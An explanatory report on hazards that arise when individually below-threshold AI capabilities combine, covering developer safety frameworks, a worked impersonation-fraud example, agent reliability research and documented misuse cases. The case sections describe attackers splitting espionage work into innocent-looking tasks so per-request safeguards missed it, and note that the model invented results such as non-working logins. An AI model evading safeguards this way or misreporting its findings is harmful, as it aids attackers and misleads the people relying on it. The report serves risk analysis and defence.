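# Hazards from combinations of ordinary AI capabilities, and how developers can identify them

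## What does it mean for a hazard to arise from a combination of capabilities?

A combination hazard is a source of harm that requires several of an AI system's capabilities at once, none of which alone reaches a level the developer treats as dangerous. A capability is something testers can show that an AI system can do, such as writing working code or holding a persuasive conversation. Some capabilities, such as planning and tool use, are general skills that help with most tasks and are not tied to any particular harm. Combination hazards matter to AI developers because their safety policies mostly set a separate limit for each capability, while many AI products now combine numerous capabilities in one system.

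Coding assistants such as Claude Code and Cursor let users install add-ons that other people wrote. *When Safe Skills Collide* (2026) describes a user who installs two of them, a research assistant that can only read files and a helper that can only access the network. Each add-on correctly passes a security rule against leaking data. Once both run inside the same coding assistant, however, it can read a private file and send it out, so the same rule flags the pair even though neither add-on has changed.

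Computer security researchers have studied problems of this kind for decades, as Spera (2026) acknowledges in *Safety is Non-Compositional*, which describes the AI version mathematically. *A Different Approach to AI Safety* (2025), the proceedings of a meeting on openness in AI, warns that an agent's actions may be harmless individually but problematic together. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) similarly notes that some combinations of safe queries to a model are unsafe.

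### What developers watch for

A safety framework is a developer's published policy on which severe risks it watches for and what it does when a model approaches them. The first appeared in September 2023. By December 2025 there were twelve, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison by METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models. California's Senate Bill 53 now requires large developers to publish one.

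In most frameworks, the developer names and tests for a few tracked capabilities, such as offensive hacking or help with biological weapons. For each, it sets one or more capability thresholds, the levels at which the framework requires stronger safeguards. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has three "Tracked Categories", which METR lists as biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement.

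In September 2026, OpenAI's model Astra reached the highest of these thresholds, "Critical", for cybersecurity, according to the company's *Path to Astra*. With the right tools and access, Astra can find unknown security flaws and work out how to exploit them across many well-protected systems, without a person guiding each step. The finding required OpenAI to add safeguards. (Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported in August that the framework was being revised.) Frameworks best handle cases like Astra's, where a developer has named a capability in advance, measured it and found it above the threshold.

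Developers base thresholds on threat models, which are accounts of who or what causes a harm, by which steps, with which resources, and against whom. Google DeepMind, according to the passage of its framework that METR quotes, analyses the main foreseeable paths to severe harm and then sets its thresholds at the smallest set of capabilities that a model would need to follow them.

A bare language model takes in text and produces text. A scaffold is the software around the model that gives it tools, memory and repeated attempts, which turns it into an agent. In the usual sequence, according to *A Different Approach to AI Safety*, a user makes a request, the model works out what the user wants and asks for missing details, and the agent plans the steps and uses one tool after another until it reaches the goal. An affordance is anything the deployed system can reach or act on, such as a browser,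 a payment account or other agents. The same model in the same scaffold can do very different things depending on whether it has the password to an empty test account or to a company's bank account. But Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) find in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* that many companies' frameworks concentrate on what models can do and how they tend to behave, and treat affordances less systematically.

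### Hazard and risk

Safety engineers separate two words that everyday speech runs together. ISO/IEC's *Safety aspects* (2014), a guide from two international standards bodies for people who draft safety standards, defines a hazard as a "potential source of harm". Risk is the probability that harm occurs, combined with how severe it is. A high-voltage line is a hazard wherever it hangs. The risk depends on how many people come near it, how likely a fault is, and whether anyone could get clear in time. (ISO's *Risk management* (2018), written for organisations of every kind, uses "risk" for any "effect of uncertainty on objectives", good effects included. The narrower safety sense is the useful one for AI hazards.)

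A third term, "risk source", matters more for combinations. ISO's *Risk management* (2021), the final draft of a standard vocabulary, defines it as an element "which alone or in combination has the potential to give rise to risk". A hazard can be a risk source, but so can something that is harmless in itself. Ziosi and colleagues give high voltage and pathogens as examples of hazards, and ambiguous decision authority and poor data as examples of other risk sources. On this reading, an AI agent's planning skill and its access to a payment account are risk sources in combination, but neither is a hazard. The hazard is the condition the system enters when all the risk sources are present together.

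Terms used in AI don't correspond exactly to those in safety engineering. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) suggests that a threat model in AI research corresponds to a "hazardous event" in the ISO/IEC guide, meaning an event that can cause harm. The match is loose because a threat model usually covers a whole route to harm and the people behind it, while a hazardous event is one occurrence along that route. Capability thresholds correspond even less closely to safety engineering terms. Ziosi and colleagues describe them as a proxy for risk, since they specify how capable a model is, whereas regulators in aviation or nuclear power would limit the probability of a fatal accident. A model below every threshold may therefore still be part of a high-risk system, depending on what someone connects it to.

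### An automated impersonation fraud

Suppose a criminal group runs an AI agent that poses as someone its victims trust, perhaps a supplier or a relative, and persuades them to send money. People have long committed this kind of fraud without AI. Here, the agent handles each case from choosing the victim to getting the payment, so a few people can run a great many cases at once.

The agent needs six components. The last column of the table gives a reasoned estimate of what the group would have left without each one; nobody has measured it for this example.

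| Component | What it contributes | What remains without it |
|---|---|---|
| Target research | Information about whom the victim trusts and what they would expect to hear | Generic messages that most people ignore |
| Persuasive writing | Messages in the manner of the trusted person | Messages that arouse suspicion |
| Sustained conversation | Consistent answers to questions and doubts over hours or days | One-way bulk mail |
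| Simple coding | Links between the other parts, and records of each case | A slower operation, with clerical work for people |
| Planning | A decision in each case about what to do next and when to give up | A person directing every case |
| Access to accounts | The means to exchange messages and receive payment | Drafts that reach nobody |

Five of these are capabilities. Access to accounts is an affordance, and whoever deploys the agent supplies it. Spera uses "capability" for both, counting software tools and connections to outside services as well as skills such as text generation. The distinction matters in practice because a developer can test a model's planning before release, but cannot test the accounts that a customer will connect to it a year later.

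All six have ordinary uses. A sales department would be glad of an agent that had every one of them.

### Three tests for a combination hazard

For a source of harm to count as a combination hazard it has to pass three tests.

A combination passes the below-threshold test if every component stays under any capability threshold that applies to it. Many components have no threshold and pass automatically. The test is applied to the level of skill the harm requires, which may be well below the model's maximum. Astra has crossed a cybersecurity threshold, but the fraud needs only simple code, and safeguards against advanced hacking would not obviously hinder it.

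Whether a hazard counts as a combination hazard also depends on which developer's framework one applies. The most common threat models in METR's comparison are biological weapons assistance, cyberattacks and automated AI research, and everyday research, coding and planning fall far short of these. Persuasive writing is harder to classify because the frameworks differ. Google DeepMind's policy covered "harmful manipulation" and NVIDIA's covered persuasion, while those of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta listed neither. If the agent's writing were good enough to cross a manipulation threshold, the same fraud would be a threshold crossing under a framework that covers manipulation and a combination hazard under one that doesn't. This difference follows from the purpose of the concept, which is to identify hazards that a given developer's own checks would miss.

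The removal test checks whether taking away any single component removes or sharply reduces the harm. Spera's strict version defines a minimal unsafe set as a set of capabilities that together enable a harm, but no longer do so if any one is missing. The smallest such set has two capabilities that enable something forbidden only when combined. Researchers can run the test on real software. *Benign in Isolation, Harmful in Composition* (2026) reports an experiment in which either of two agent add-ons alone led to almost no harm, but both together led to a great deal of it with several models.

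The removal test excludes abilities that don't contribute to the hazard. An agent that defrauds people in their own language may also be able to translate poetry, but taking that ability away changes nothing, so it is not part of the hazard. The test uses the looser wording "sharply reduces" because fraud comes in degrees, whereas in Spera's mathematics a harm is either reachable or not. This wording makes some components debatable, such as simple coding, which is the weakest of the six in the table because the group could hire a programmer for a week instead. Whether removing it makes a sharp difference depends on the group's money and contacts, so the test gives a definite answer only once somebody has specified the attackers and their other resources. The test can also wrongly exclude components that can stand in for each other. Removing either one leaves the harm intact, so the pair has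 to count as a single component.

Under the coverage test, a danger counts as a combination hazard only if no existing threshold measures the combined ability. Offensive hacking combines skills such as reading code, planning and using tools. An agent that uses them to break into well-protected systems is dangerous, but OpenAI's Critical threshold already describes that ability, so the danger is not a combination hazard in the sense used here. By contrast, the threat models that METR lists for the twelve policies do not explicitly include automated fraud, although a company could interpret a few broad entries, such as "malicious use", to cover it.

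A developer might reply that the omission is deliberate because frameworks deal with severe harm. One definition of catastrophe that Feakins and colleagues cite from the AI safety literature starts at billions of dollars in damage or thousands of deaths. Defrauding one family falls far below that threshold, but an agent that defrauds hundreds of thousands of families might reach it. The severity would then come from the scale of the operation, even though no single step is more sophisticated than before.

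Only the removal test concerns the system and the world it acts in. The other two concern the framework, so a developer could stop a hazard from counting as a combination hazard by writing a new threshold for it. The fraud would be no harder to commit until someone acted on the result.

### Two look-alikes

A hazard can appear to come from a combination of capabilities when it actually comes from a single capability that the developer under-measured. Suppose an agent breaks into a company's network although its model had scored below the threshold on the developer's hacking test. The test may have been too weak. Ziosi and colleagues note that evaluators may give a model less computing time, fewer attempts, or poorer tools and scaffolding than it will have in later use. If a fairer test puts the model over the threshold, then its hacking capability was dangerous all along. The developer's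 framework already tracked that capability, so the developer needs a better test of it.

A combination hazard is easy to confuse with a single capability that earlier tests underestimated, because a scaffold can bring out either. Developers can tell them apart by retesting each component under the best conditions a real user could arrange. If every component still falls short of its threshold but the assembled agent still causes the harm, the hazard comes from the combination.

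A sudden improvement in one skill can mislead in a similar way. Suppose fraud losses jump just after the release of a model that converses far more naturally than its predecessor. The improvement in conversation may be enough to explain the jump, or it may be the last component of a combination to become good enough. Components seldom reach that point at the same time, and the last to do so will always look like the cause. Developers can distinguish the two cases by giving the improved skill to a system that lacks the others. If that system can still talk people out of their savings with no research, no planning and no accounts of its own, conversation is dangerous by itself, and the developer should measure it directly. If the harm disappears, the hazard came from adding the new skill to components that were already in place.

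### Two places to start looking

A developer can search for combination hazards by starting from either capabilities or harms. In capability-first identification, the developer lists what a system can do and considers what harms those abilities could enable. For the fraud, an analyst would start with the writing, conversation and planning abilities that testers had found in the model, add the accounts that a customer might connect, and identify impersonation as a harm that the combination could enable.

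Threat-model-first identification begins with a harm and works back to the steps and abilities it would require. In this example, the analyst would start with the victim's lost money, trace the events that must have come before it, and arrive at the same six components.

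## How can skills that are harmless alone become dangerous together?

The impersonation fraud needs six ordinary components, and components like these can become hazardous together in four ways. First, some harms require several components at once, so they can't occur until the last one is available. Second, a long chain of steps fails if any step fails, so a modest gain in reliability at each step can turn an operation that almost never works into one that usually does. Third, many operations have needed a person for at least one step, which limits how often anyone can carry them out, and automating that step removes the limit. Fourth, an operation that rarely succeeds becomes profitable once each attempt costs little enough.

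### Harms that need several things at once

Spera models how capabilities combine using rules of the form "these capabilities together give that one". The closure of a set of capabilities is everything reachable from it by applying the rules until nothing new appears. In Spera's worked example, a travel assistant starts with the ability to interpret a customer's request and look up the customer's profile. Interpreting the request lets it search for flights, hotels and visa requirements. Combining the profile with the flight and hotel searches lets it find the best price, which leads to bookings. After five rounds, the closure contains all twelve capabilities in the example, including a discounted package that requires a flight booking, a hotel booking and insurance together.

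To study safety, Spera marks some points as forbidden and counts a set as safe if its closure contains none of them. Three points are enough to show that two safe sets can have an unsafe union. Let *a* and *b* be skills and *f* a forbidden outcome, with a single rule: *a* and *b* together give *f*. Then

- the closure of {*a*} is {*a*}, which is safe;
- the closure of {*b*} is {*b*}, which is safe;
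- the closure of {*a*, *b*} is {*a*, *b*, *f*}, which is unsafe.

A file reader and a network helper that a user installs in the same coding assistant can be dangerous together even if each is harmless alone, because some capabilities require both. If each new capability depended on only one existing capability, anything possible with both tools would already be possible with one of them, and checking each tool separately would be enough.

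Every subset of a safe set is also safe, because removing capabilities can never give a rule an input it lacked, so the closure of the smaller set lies inside the closure of the larger one. A developer who has shown that ten tools are safe together could therefore ship any selection of them, provided none of the tools is protective. If one of the ten is a filter that blocks suspicious payments, the other nine may be dangerous without it. Spera's rules cannot represent this because they only add capabilities.

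Spera also examined 900 task records from two public benchmarks for tool-using agents and found that 42.6% contained at least one step that depended on several capabilities together. The share was 47.4% in one benchmark, where an automated rule identified the dependencies, and 36.5% in the other. Spera's planned replication on two more benchmarks was still pending. The records describe everyday tasks, so they are evidence that such steps are common in agents' work, but not that they often lead to harm.

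Spera works at the company Minerva CQ, and a provisional patent covers the paper's methods, so Spera has a commercial interest in the framework. Readers can check the three-point example and the subset result by hand, and both are correct. Two of the paper's other theorems fail the same kind of check.

### Two theorems that fail

One of them states that new capabilities bring diminishing returns, meaning that the more a system already has, the less a further capability adds to its closure. The three-point example contradicts this. Starting from nothing, *a* and *b* each add one point to the closure alone, but together they add three, because *f* comes with them. So *b* adds one point by itself and two once *a* is present, which is an increasing return. The error in the proof is the assumption that the size of a closure always behaves like a mathematical rank, which does have diminishing returns.

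Spera uses the theorem to guarantee that a system which always acquires the most useful capability next will get at least 63% of the best possible gain, but because of the mistake, that guarantee no longer follows. For the same reason, an analyst who ranks capabilities by what each one adds alone may put the missing part of a dangerous combination near the bottom of the list.

The other faulty theorem concerns the minimal unsafe sets behind the removal test. Spera states that deciding whether a given set is one of these is coNP-complete. Nobody knows a fast general method for coNP-complete problems, and most computer scientists expect that none exists, but there is a fast method for this one. A developer can compute the closure of the set and confirm that it contains a forbidden outcome, then leave out each member in turn and confirm that the closure of the rest contains none. Smaller subsets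 need no separate check, because every subset of a safe set is safe.

This takes seven closure computations for the six components of the fraud, and each one is quick by Spera's own analysis. The question therefore cannot be coNP-complete unless P equals coNP, which would mean that every problem in coNP has a fast solution.

Listing all the minimal unsafe sets can be infeasible. If a harm takes twenty steps and each step can be done with either of two skills, there are 2²⁰ ways to choose the skills, so that one harm has more than a million minimal unsafe sets.

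### Searching forwards and backwards

If analysts knew every capability, rule and harm, they would reach the same result whether they started from capabilities or from harms. In Spera's terms, the forward search computes the closure of a system's capabilities and checks whether it contains a forbidden outcome. The backward search starts with the forbidden outcome, finds the rules that produce it, replaces the outcome with those rules' inputs, and repeats the process for each input. The analyst then removes unnecessary members from the resulting sets to get the minimal unsafe sets. A system is unsafe if it contains any of these sets.

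The two searches always agree. If the system contains a minimal unsafe set, the system's closure includes that set's closure, which contains a forbidden outcome, so the forward search finds the harm. Conversely, if the forward search finds a harm, we can remove capabilities from the system one at a time until removing any other would leave no harm reachable. This process must end, and the remaining capabilities form a minimal unsafe set, which the backward search would have listed.

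The forward and backward searches differ only because analysts work from incomplete lists. If nobody has thought of a harm, the backward search cannot start from it, while the forward search may reach it without anyone recognising it as harmful. If nobody has listed a capability, the forward search cannot use it, but the backward search can identify it as a requirement, which gives analysts a reason to test for it. Both searches can fail if analysts leave out a rule.

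### Chains of steps

In Spera's model, a rule always works once its inputs are present, but real agents make mistakes. If each step in a chain succeeds independently with probability *p*, and all *n* steps must succeed, the chain succeeds with probability *p*ⁿ. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) use this to calculate that the success rate falls to a chosen level *s* after ln *s* / ln *p* steps. The table applies both formulas and adds a column for an agent that may try each step up to three times.

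| Success rate per step | Twenty steps, one try each | Twenty steps, up to three tries each | Length at which half of all runs succeed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 1% | 85% | about 3 steps |
| 90% | 12% | 98% | about 7 steps |
| 99% | 82% | over 99.9% | about 69 steps |
| 99.9% | 98% | over 99.9% | about 693 steps |

Small gains on a test of single steps can greatly increase the chance of completing a long operation. Raising the success rate per step from 90% to 99% raises the success rate of a twenty-step operation from about 12% to about 82%. Going from 99% to 99.9% adds less than one percentage point to the test score but makes operations ten times as long feasible.

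Retries can raise a system's success rate as much as a better model can. If a step succeeds 80% of the time, three tries in a row all fail only 0.8% of the time, so allowing three tries raises the step's success rate to 99.2%. A task with twenty such steps then succeeds 85% of the time. The scaffold supplies the retries, and the model's success rate on a single try stays at 80%.

The calculation assumes that the tries are independent and that a check reliably detects failed ones. If the check instead accepts one wrong result in ten, the success rate over twenty steps drops from 85% to 54%, because a single undetected error ruins the chain.

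Some steps also allow only one try. In the fraud, the agent can run its code in private until it works, but it cannot take back a message that has made a victim suspicious. Retries help an attacker most during preparation, when mistakes do little damage and nobody outside sees them.

### How agents perform on long tasks

Sinha and colleagues tested execution separately from planning. They gave models a dictionary that assigned numbers to common words, then supplied words turn by turn and asked for a running total of their numbers. Nearly all the models got the first step right almost every time. But when they had to answer without reasoning in writing first, even the best model, Qwen3-32B, made a mistake within 15 turns in more than half its runs.

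Written reasoning made a large difference. When the researchers gave models many words at once and required at least 80% accuracy, GPT-5 could execute 2,176 steps in one turn and Claude 4 Sonnet 432. Both were leading models in 2025, and newer ones have since replaced them.

In *Long-Horizon State Tracking in LLMs*, Pai and Xian (2026) had a model compute an MD5 hash, a 32-character code derived from a text. The computation takes 196 tool calls, and the model has to carry four large numbers correctly from one call to the next. They used gpt-oss-120b, an open model that activates only about 5.5 billion parameters at a time. With one hosting provider, 21 of the 34 runs that produced an answer were correct (62%). If the model had succeeded at each step 99% of the time, about 14% would have been correct. Another 71 runs produced no answer, some because the researchers had aborted them during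 development, so 20% of all 105 runs gave a correct answer.

The scaffold strongly affected success in this experiment too. Success fell sharply when the scaffold stopped passing the model's earlier reasoning back at each turn, even though the model, prompt and input were unchanged.

The longest error-free chain comes from *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025), in which a system solved the Towers of Hanoi puzzle with twenty disks and made all 1,048,575 moves correctly. The system assigned each move to a new call to gpt-4.1-mini, a small and cheap model, and gave it only the strategy, the previous move and the current position of the disks. For every move, it discarded answers that were too long or badly formatted and collected others until one was three votes ahead of any other.

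Voting can replace the reliable check that ordinary retries need, because the right answer only has to come up more often than any wrong one. If answers are right 99% of the time and there is only one wrong alternative, then by Meyerson and colleagues' formula the wrong answer gets a three-vote lead first in about one in a million steps.

Majority voting works best when each vote covers only a few steps. Sinha and colleagues found that it only slightly increased the length of the tasks a model could execute in one turn. Meyerson and colleagues calculate that the cost rises exponentially with the number of steps each vote covers, because long sequences of answers seldom match exactly.

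In all three experiments, the researchers supplied the procedure, whereas a criminal operation seldom comes with instructions that divide it into a million small steps. The results are therefore evidence of how reliably models can carry out a plan, but much weaker evidence of whether a model could devise one.

### Where independence fails

The table also uses a fixed success rate for each step, but that rate can depend on the rest of the task. In *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, Zhao (2026) gave Qwen3-8B chains of simple arithmetic in which each step used the previous result. The model got all of the first 24 steps right in 697 of 800 runs when they made up the whole task, but in only 573 of 800 when the same steps were the first half of a 48-step task. Most of the difference came from the longer lists of numbers in the prompt.

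A model's errors can also cause more errors later in a task. Sinha and colleagues inserted wrong answers into the record of a model's earlier turns and found that its accuracy at turn 100 fell as they inserted more. Qwen3 models that reasoned before answering did not have this problem.

A scaffold can recover some of the accuracy lost on long tasks. When Zhao set the second half of the long task as a new task, starting from the correct intermediate result, the error rate fell back to that of a short task. In real use, an agent would need some way to verify the intermediate result before restarting from it.

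Retries of the same task are not independent either. An agent's time horizon, as METR defines it, is how long a human expert takes on tasks that the agent completes half the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* puts GPT-5's at about two hours and 17 minutes. GPT-5 succeeded on every attempt at about a third of tasks around that length, failed every attempt at about another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

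Suppose the agent's success rate on the mixed third was 50%. A single try would then succeed on half of all the tasks. Three tries per task would raise that to 62.5%, rather than the 87.5% expected if tries were independent, because retrying doesn't help with the tasks on which the agent always fails.

Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, analyzed METR's data for 26 AI systems and found that repeated runs of one system on one task either all succeeded or all failed in 83% of cases. Their baseline statistical model, which treats runs as independent, predicted about 60%. In *MultiVerse* (2026), a benchmark for agents that use tools, repeating a task with the same model and scaffold (the software around the model) changed the outcome in about 21% of pairs. Switching between two of the scaffolds meant for end users changed it in about 25%, so an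 attacker gains a little variety by changing the scaffold.

Some mistakes recur in the same place. Seven of Pai and Xian's long runs skipped rounds 40 to 47 of the hash computation, and none of the successful runs did. Voting on individual calls cannot fix a step that the agent never requests. Meyerson and colleagues also found more moves where the first two votes were both wrong than independent errors would produce, although discarding long and malformed answers reduced the number. One move took 18 rounds of voting.

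Researchers disagree about what can be inferred from time horizons about failure within a task. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) proposed that an agent is equally likely to fail in each minute of a task, measured by the time a human would need, much as an atom is equally likely to decay at any moment. Ord, whose hypothesis this was, abandoned it in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026) after another analyst's work convinced him that the failure rate declines as a task proceeds.

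Zhao shows that the time-horizon curve cannot establish whether the failure rate declines within individual tasks. Agents tend to fail harder tasks early, so the average failure rate can appear to decline even if the rate stays constant or rises within every task.

Estimates at high levels of reliability are therefore very uncertain. Ord compares two curves that fit the data about equally well. Under one, the longest task an agent can complete 99% of the time is a twentieth as long as under the other. Someone planning to use agents in a hospital needs to know which curve is right, but a fraudster doesn't, because fraud can be profitable even if most attempts fail.

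### The last step that needed a person

Spera counts "human-assisted processes" as capabilities. By that definition, a gang with a person directing every case can already reach the harm. Replacing that person with planning software affects how many cases the gang can handle but not the closure. Spera's model leaves out the number of cases because it treats a capability, once available, as available without limit, whereas a person can work only so many hours in a week.

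Suppose each case of fraud takes ten hours of human work, so one person working forty hours a week can handle four. If software takes over nine and a half of those hours, the same person can handle eighty, but that person's time still limits the number of cases. Automating the last half hour saves far less labour per case than the earlier automation did, but it ends the operation's dependence on staff. The number of cases is then limited by computing power, accounts and the supply of victims.

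Reliability often determines when the person can leave. If each step succeeds 90% of the time, seven in eight unattended twenty-step cases go wrong, so somebody has to watch and correct them. At 99%, four in five finish without help, and the gang may decide to accept the failure of the rest. Speed is another reason to remove the person. METR reports that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, so a human supervisor can easily become the slowest part of the operation.

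Human accomplices can also act as a safeguard, because they may refuse, demand a larger share, or go to the police. A gang that needs thirty people to talk to victims has to find thirty who are willing, and any of them could expose the others. If the gang automates the conversations, it avoids those risks and doesn't have to pay wages.

Serious harm can also occur when people remain involved. In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) argue that tool use, long sequences of actions, speed and wide deployment raise concern in combination, although none of them establishes that a catastrophe will follow. They add that people can do severe harm with systems that have little autonomy. Their analysis is conceptual and contains no measurements, but this caution is sound, because one skilled attacker who uses AI for part of the work may do more damage than amateurs running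 a fully automated operation.

A developer could look in advance for the last step that a human still has to supply. Spera defines a "near-miss frontier" as the capabilities that a system lacks and that would each, if added alone, complete some rule. Spera uses it to list what an agent can safely acquire, but the same calculation would work for forbidden outcomes if the developer removed the human contributions from the system's set of capabilities. If adding a single skill then made a harm reachable, that skill would be one to watch for in the next model, however ordinary it looked on its own.

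### Cheaper attempts

Fully automating an operation can make it worthwhile by lowering its cost, even if the operation is no more skilful than before. An attempt that costs *c* and brings in *G* with probability *p* is profitable on average when *p* × *G* is greater than *c*. Suppose one attempted fraud in a thousand succeeds and brings in $2,000, for an average return of $2 per attempt. A gang that pays $20 in wages per attempt loses an average of $18 each time, but would make $1.50 if an agent could do the work for 50 cents.

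A $10,000 budget buys 500 attempts at $20 each, which give a 39% chance of at least one success. At 50 cents each, the same budget buys 20,000 attempts, which would produce about 20 successes. A test of how persuasive the agent is would give the same score in both cases.

Scam attempts on different victims are closer to independent than retries of one task. A message that fails with one person may work on another, who has different worries and relatives. But a bank that learns to recognise the pattern can block many attempts at once, so they are not fully independent. More attempts also give defenders more examples to learn from, so the success rate may fall.

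Cheap attempts can also make up for a weaker model. Meyerson and colleagues recommend choosing the model with the lowest ratio of price per answer to success rate, and of the commercial models they compared, gpt-4.1-mini was the cheapest for their task. With one step per call, the expected cost grows only slightly faster than the number of steps. By their formula, a million-step task costs about two thousand times as much as a thousand-step task. An attacker whose operation divides into small, repeatable steps may therefore have little need for a developer's most capable model, which usually has the strongest safeguards.

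## Where have such hazards been observed or measured?

Most of the field evidence comes from cases in which criminals and spies misused commercial AI systems. Much of it comes from a single company, Anthropic, which develops the Claude models and publishes accounts of misuse it has detected and stopped. Researchers have also measured parts of the problem under controlled conditions, including how people react to AI-written phishing messages and how often add-ons that look safe individually become risky in pairs.

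### An extortion campaign run with a coding agent

In 2025, a criminal used Claude Code to steal data from organisations and threaten to publish it. According to Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (August 2025), the campaign may have affected at least 17 organisations in a single month, including health care providers, emergency services and government bodies. The ransom demands started at $75,000 and sometimes exceeded $500,000.

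The agent looked for vulnerable systems, helped the criminal break into them and wrote malicious software. It also sorted the stolen files, studied each victim's finances to decide how much to demand, and wrote ransom notes with threats tailored to the victim's industry. A bookkeeper and a copywriter could do these later tasks without any hacking skill. Anthropic concludes that AI assistance let one person have the effect of a criminal team.

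Anthropic's account of the case does not include the model version, any capability threshold that the model had crossed, or a figure for ransoms paid. The ransom notes it prints are simulations.

Even Anthropic's descriptions don't make clear how much the agent decided for itself. In August, the company wrote that Claude Code made both tactical and strategic decisions. Three months later, when it compared this campaign with a more automated one, it wrote that humans had remained "very much in the loop".

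### Jobs held with borrowed skills

Another case in the same report is closer to a combination hazard. North Korean operatives used Claude to get and keep remote jobs at technology companies under false identities, and their salaries went to the North Korean state. Claude helped them invent career histories, write applications, prepare for interviews, do the programming and answer colleagues' messages.

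Almost all of this was everyday work. Anthropic classified 61% of the activity as building the visible parts of websites and apps, 26% as general programming, 10% as interview preparation and 3% as server-side programming. About 80% of the use was consistent with someone already having a job.

North Korea used to train its IT workers for years at elite universities, which limited how many it could deploy. Anthropic argues that AI removed this limit, because the operators it observed seemed unable to write basic code or communicate professionally in English without help. Its simulated examples of their questions include one about what a smiling emoticon means.

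This is an inference from what the operators asked, and heavy use doesn't prove dependence, since many competent programmers also give routine work to an AI. The size of the harm is uncertain too. Anthropic cites FBI assessments that the scheme earns North Korea hundreds of millions of dollars a year, but the scheme is older than these AI tools, and there is no estimate of how much of the money depends on them.

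### An espionage campaign built from common tools

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected an operation it attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group. Its report, *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), describes attempts to break into roughly 30 targets, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. The company confirmed a handful of successful intrusions, in which the attackers stole login details and internal data.

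The attackers relied overwhelmingly on standard, freely available security tools. They focused their own development on a scaffold that connected these tools to Claude Code, split each attack into small technical tasks and tracked progress over several days. Each task looked legitimate by itself, and the attackers hid the overall purpose.

The attackers' concealment of their purpose is a separate problem from the combination of capabilities, although both occurred here. A safeguard that checks requests one at a time can miss an attack even if the model's hacking ability is well known and far above a threshold. Better tests of the model before release would not have revealed the attackers' purpose.

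Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80 to 90% of the tactical work. In one example, Claude spent one to four hours finding and exploiting a weakness, while a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing its findings and approving the next stage. The review probably mattered more than its length suggests, because Claude often overstated its findings and sometimes invented results, such as login details that didn't work, so the attackers had to check its claims carefully.

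The report drew criticism because it omits the technical evidence that security companies usually publish, such as the internet addresses and file fingerprints that let other defenders search for the same attackers. Anthropic says it notified the authorities, industry partners and affected organisations, but readers cannot check the attribution to China or how much of the work the AI did.

The 80 to 90% figure may also be too high. Anthropic derived it from the speed, volume and pattern of requests to Claude, so it leaves out any time the attackers spent elsewhere, such as building the scaffold or checking results by hand. As with the extortion case, Anthropic gives no model version and mentions no threshold.

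### What set the espionage group apart

Anthropic later compared this group with other attackers. In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) examined 832 accounts that the company had banned for malicious hacking between March 2025 and March 2026. They matched each account's activity to a public catalogue of attackers' techniques and gave the account a risk score from 0 to 100.

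The espionage group had the maximum risk score of 100 but used only 30 techniques. Dozens of medium-risk accounts used about as many, and several low-risk accounts used more. Across all 832 accounts, the number of techniques correlated only weakly with the risk score (0.27, where 1 is a perfect correlation). Guru and colleagues conclude that the group stood out because its scaffold let the model carry out many stages of an attack in sequence.

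If the researchers are right, an analyst who counted the group's techniques would have underestimated the danger it posed, as one would expect when the danger comes from how the techniques work together. But the explanation rests on a single case. The catalogue has no entry for this kind of orchestration, so the researchers could not check whether it also raised the risk of other accounts. The score also includes intelligence about the attacker and the damage done, so a state-sponsored group with confirmed government victims would rank high on both with or without a clever scaffold.

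### Wider use in 2026

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. By then, the espionage group's method had spread to every class of attacker that Anthropic investigated, including individuals working alone, and publicly available software reproduced much of the scaffold. In one case, criminals broke into a software provider and then collected more than 2,100 sets of access credentials, covering over 40 organisations, in about 34 hours, with AI agents doing nearly all the work.

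The attackers used Anthropic's Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models. The company found no misuse of its more capable Fable or Mythos-class models, apart from one case of illicit distillation, in which someone trains a new model on another model's answers. This pattern may mean that a good scaffold and cheap attempts can make up for a weaker model. But Anthropic's safeguards on the stronger models block much harmful hacking work, so attackers may have preferred those models and failed to get anything useful from them.

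Anthropic chose these cases because they were notable or novel, so they don't show how common such operations are.

In July 2026, OpenAI models were involved in a security breach at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The breach fell under hacking, a capability that OpenAI already tracked in its framework.

### Faster and cheaper, but not new

The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the British government's cyber security agency, has a broader view than any single AI company. *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that on 24 November the NCSC described a rise since September in attacks that used AI agents. The attackers took agent software designed for testing an organisation's defences and ran it on cheap open models, or on commercial models through illegally resold access.

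Compared with people who lack such software, the agents worked faster, searched more thoroughly, learned from failures at once and cost little to run on a large scale. The NCSC credited the agent software with "an uplift in capability", although it found that none of the weaknesses the agents exploited were new and that their tools offered nothing a typical attacker could not already get. Faster searching can make a familiar weakness more dangerous. An exposed password may cause no harm for years if a person needs days to find it, but an agent can find it in minutes and then move on to the next organisation.

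Organisations in several sectors have reported incidents, and press reports have linked one of the programs to a compromise of the European Commission in October. The size of the rise is hard to judge because Martin's account includes no total for incidents or losses. It is also hard to judge because the agents are noisy and easy to detect, so defenders may notice a larger share of these attacks than of quieter ones by human intruders.

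The NCSC adds that good security practice would have prevented nearly everything it saw. Many victims could therefore have protected themselves without any change to the models, which limits what the finding implies about AI developers. The agency identified the agent software but not the models, so readers also cannot tell whether any developer had declared a threshold crossed.

NCSC's *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), part of the agency's annual review, similarly expects AI to make attackers faster and more efficient rather than to change their goals. That assessment may soon be incomplete. NCSC's *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response*, published in December, warns that progress in the most advanced models changes the risk calculation for every organisation.

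### Phishing messages rated by volunteers

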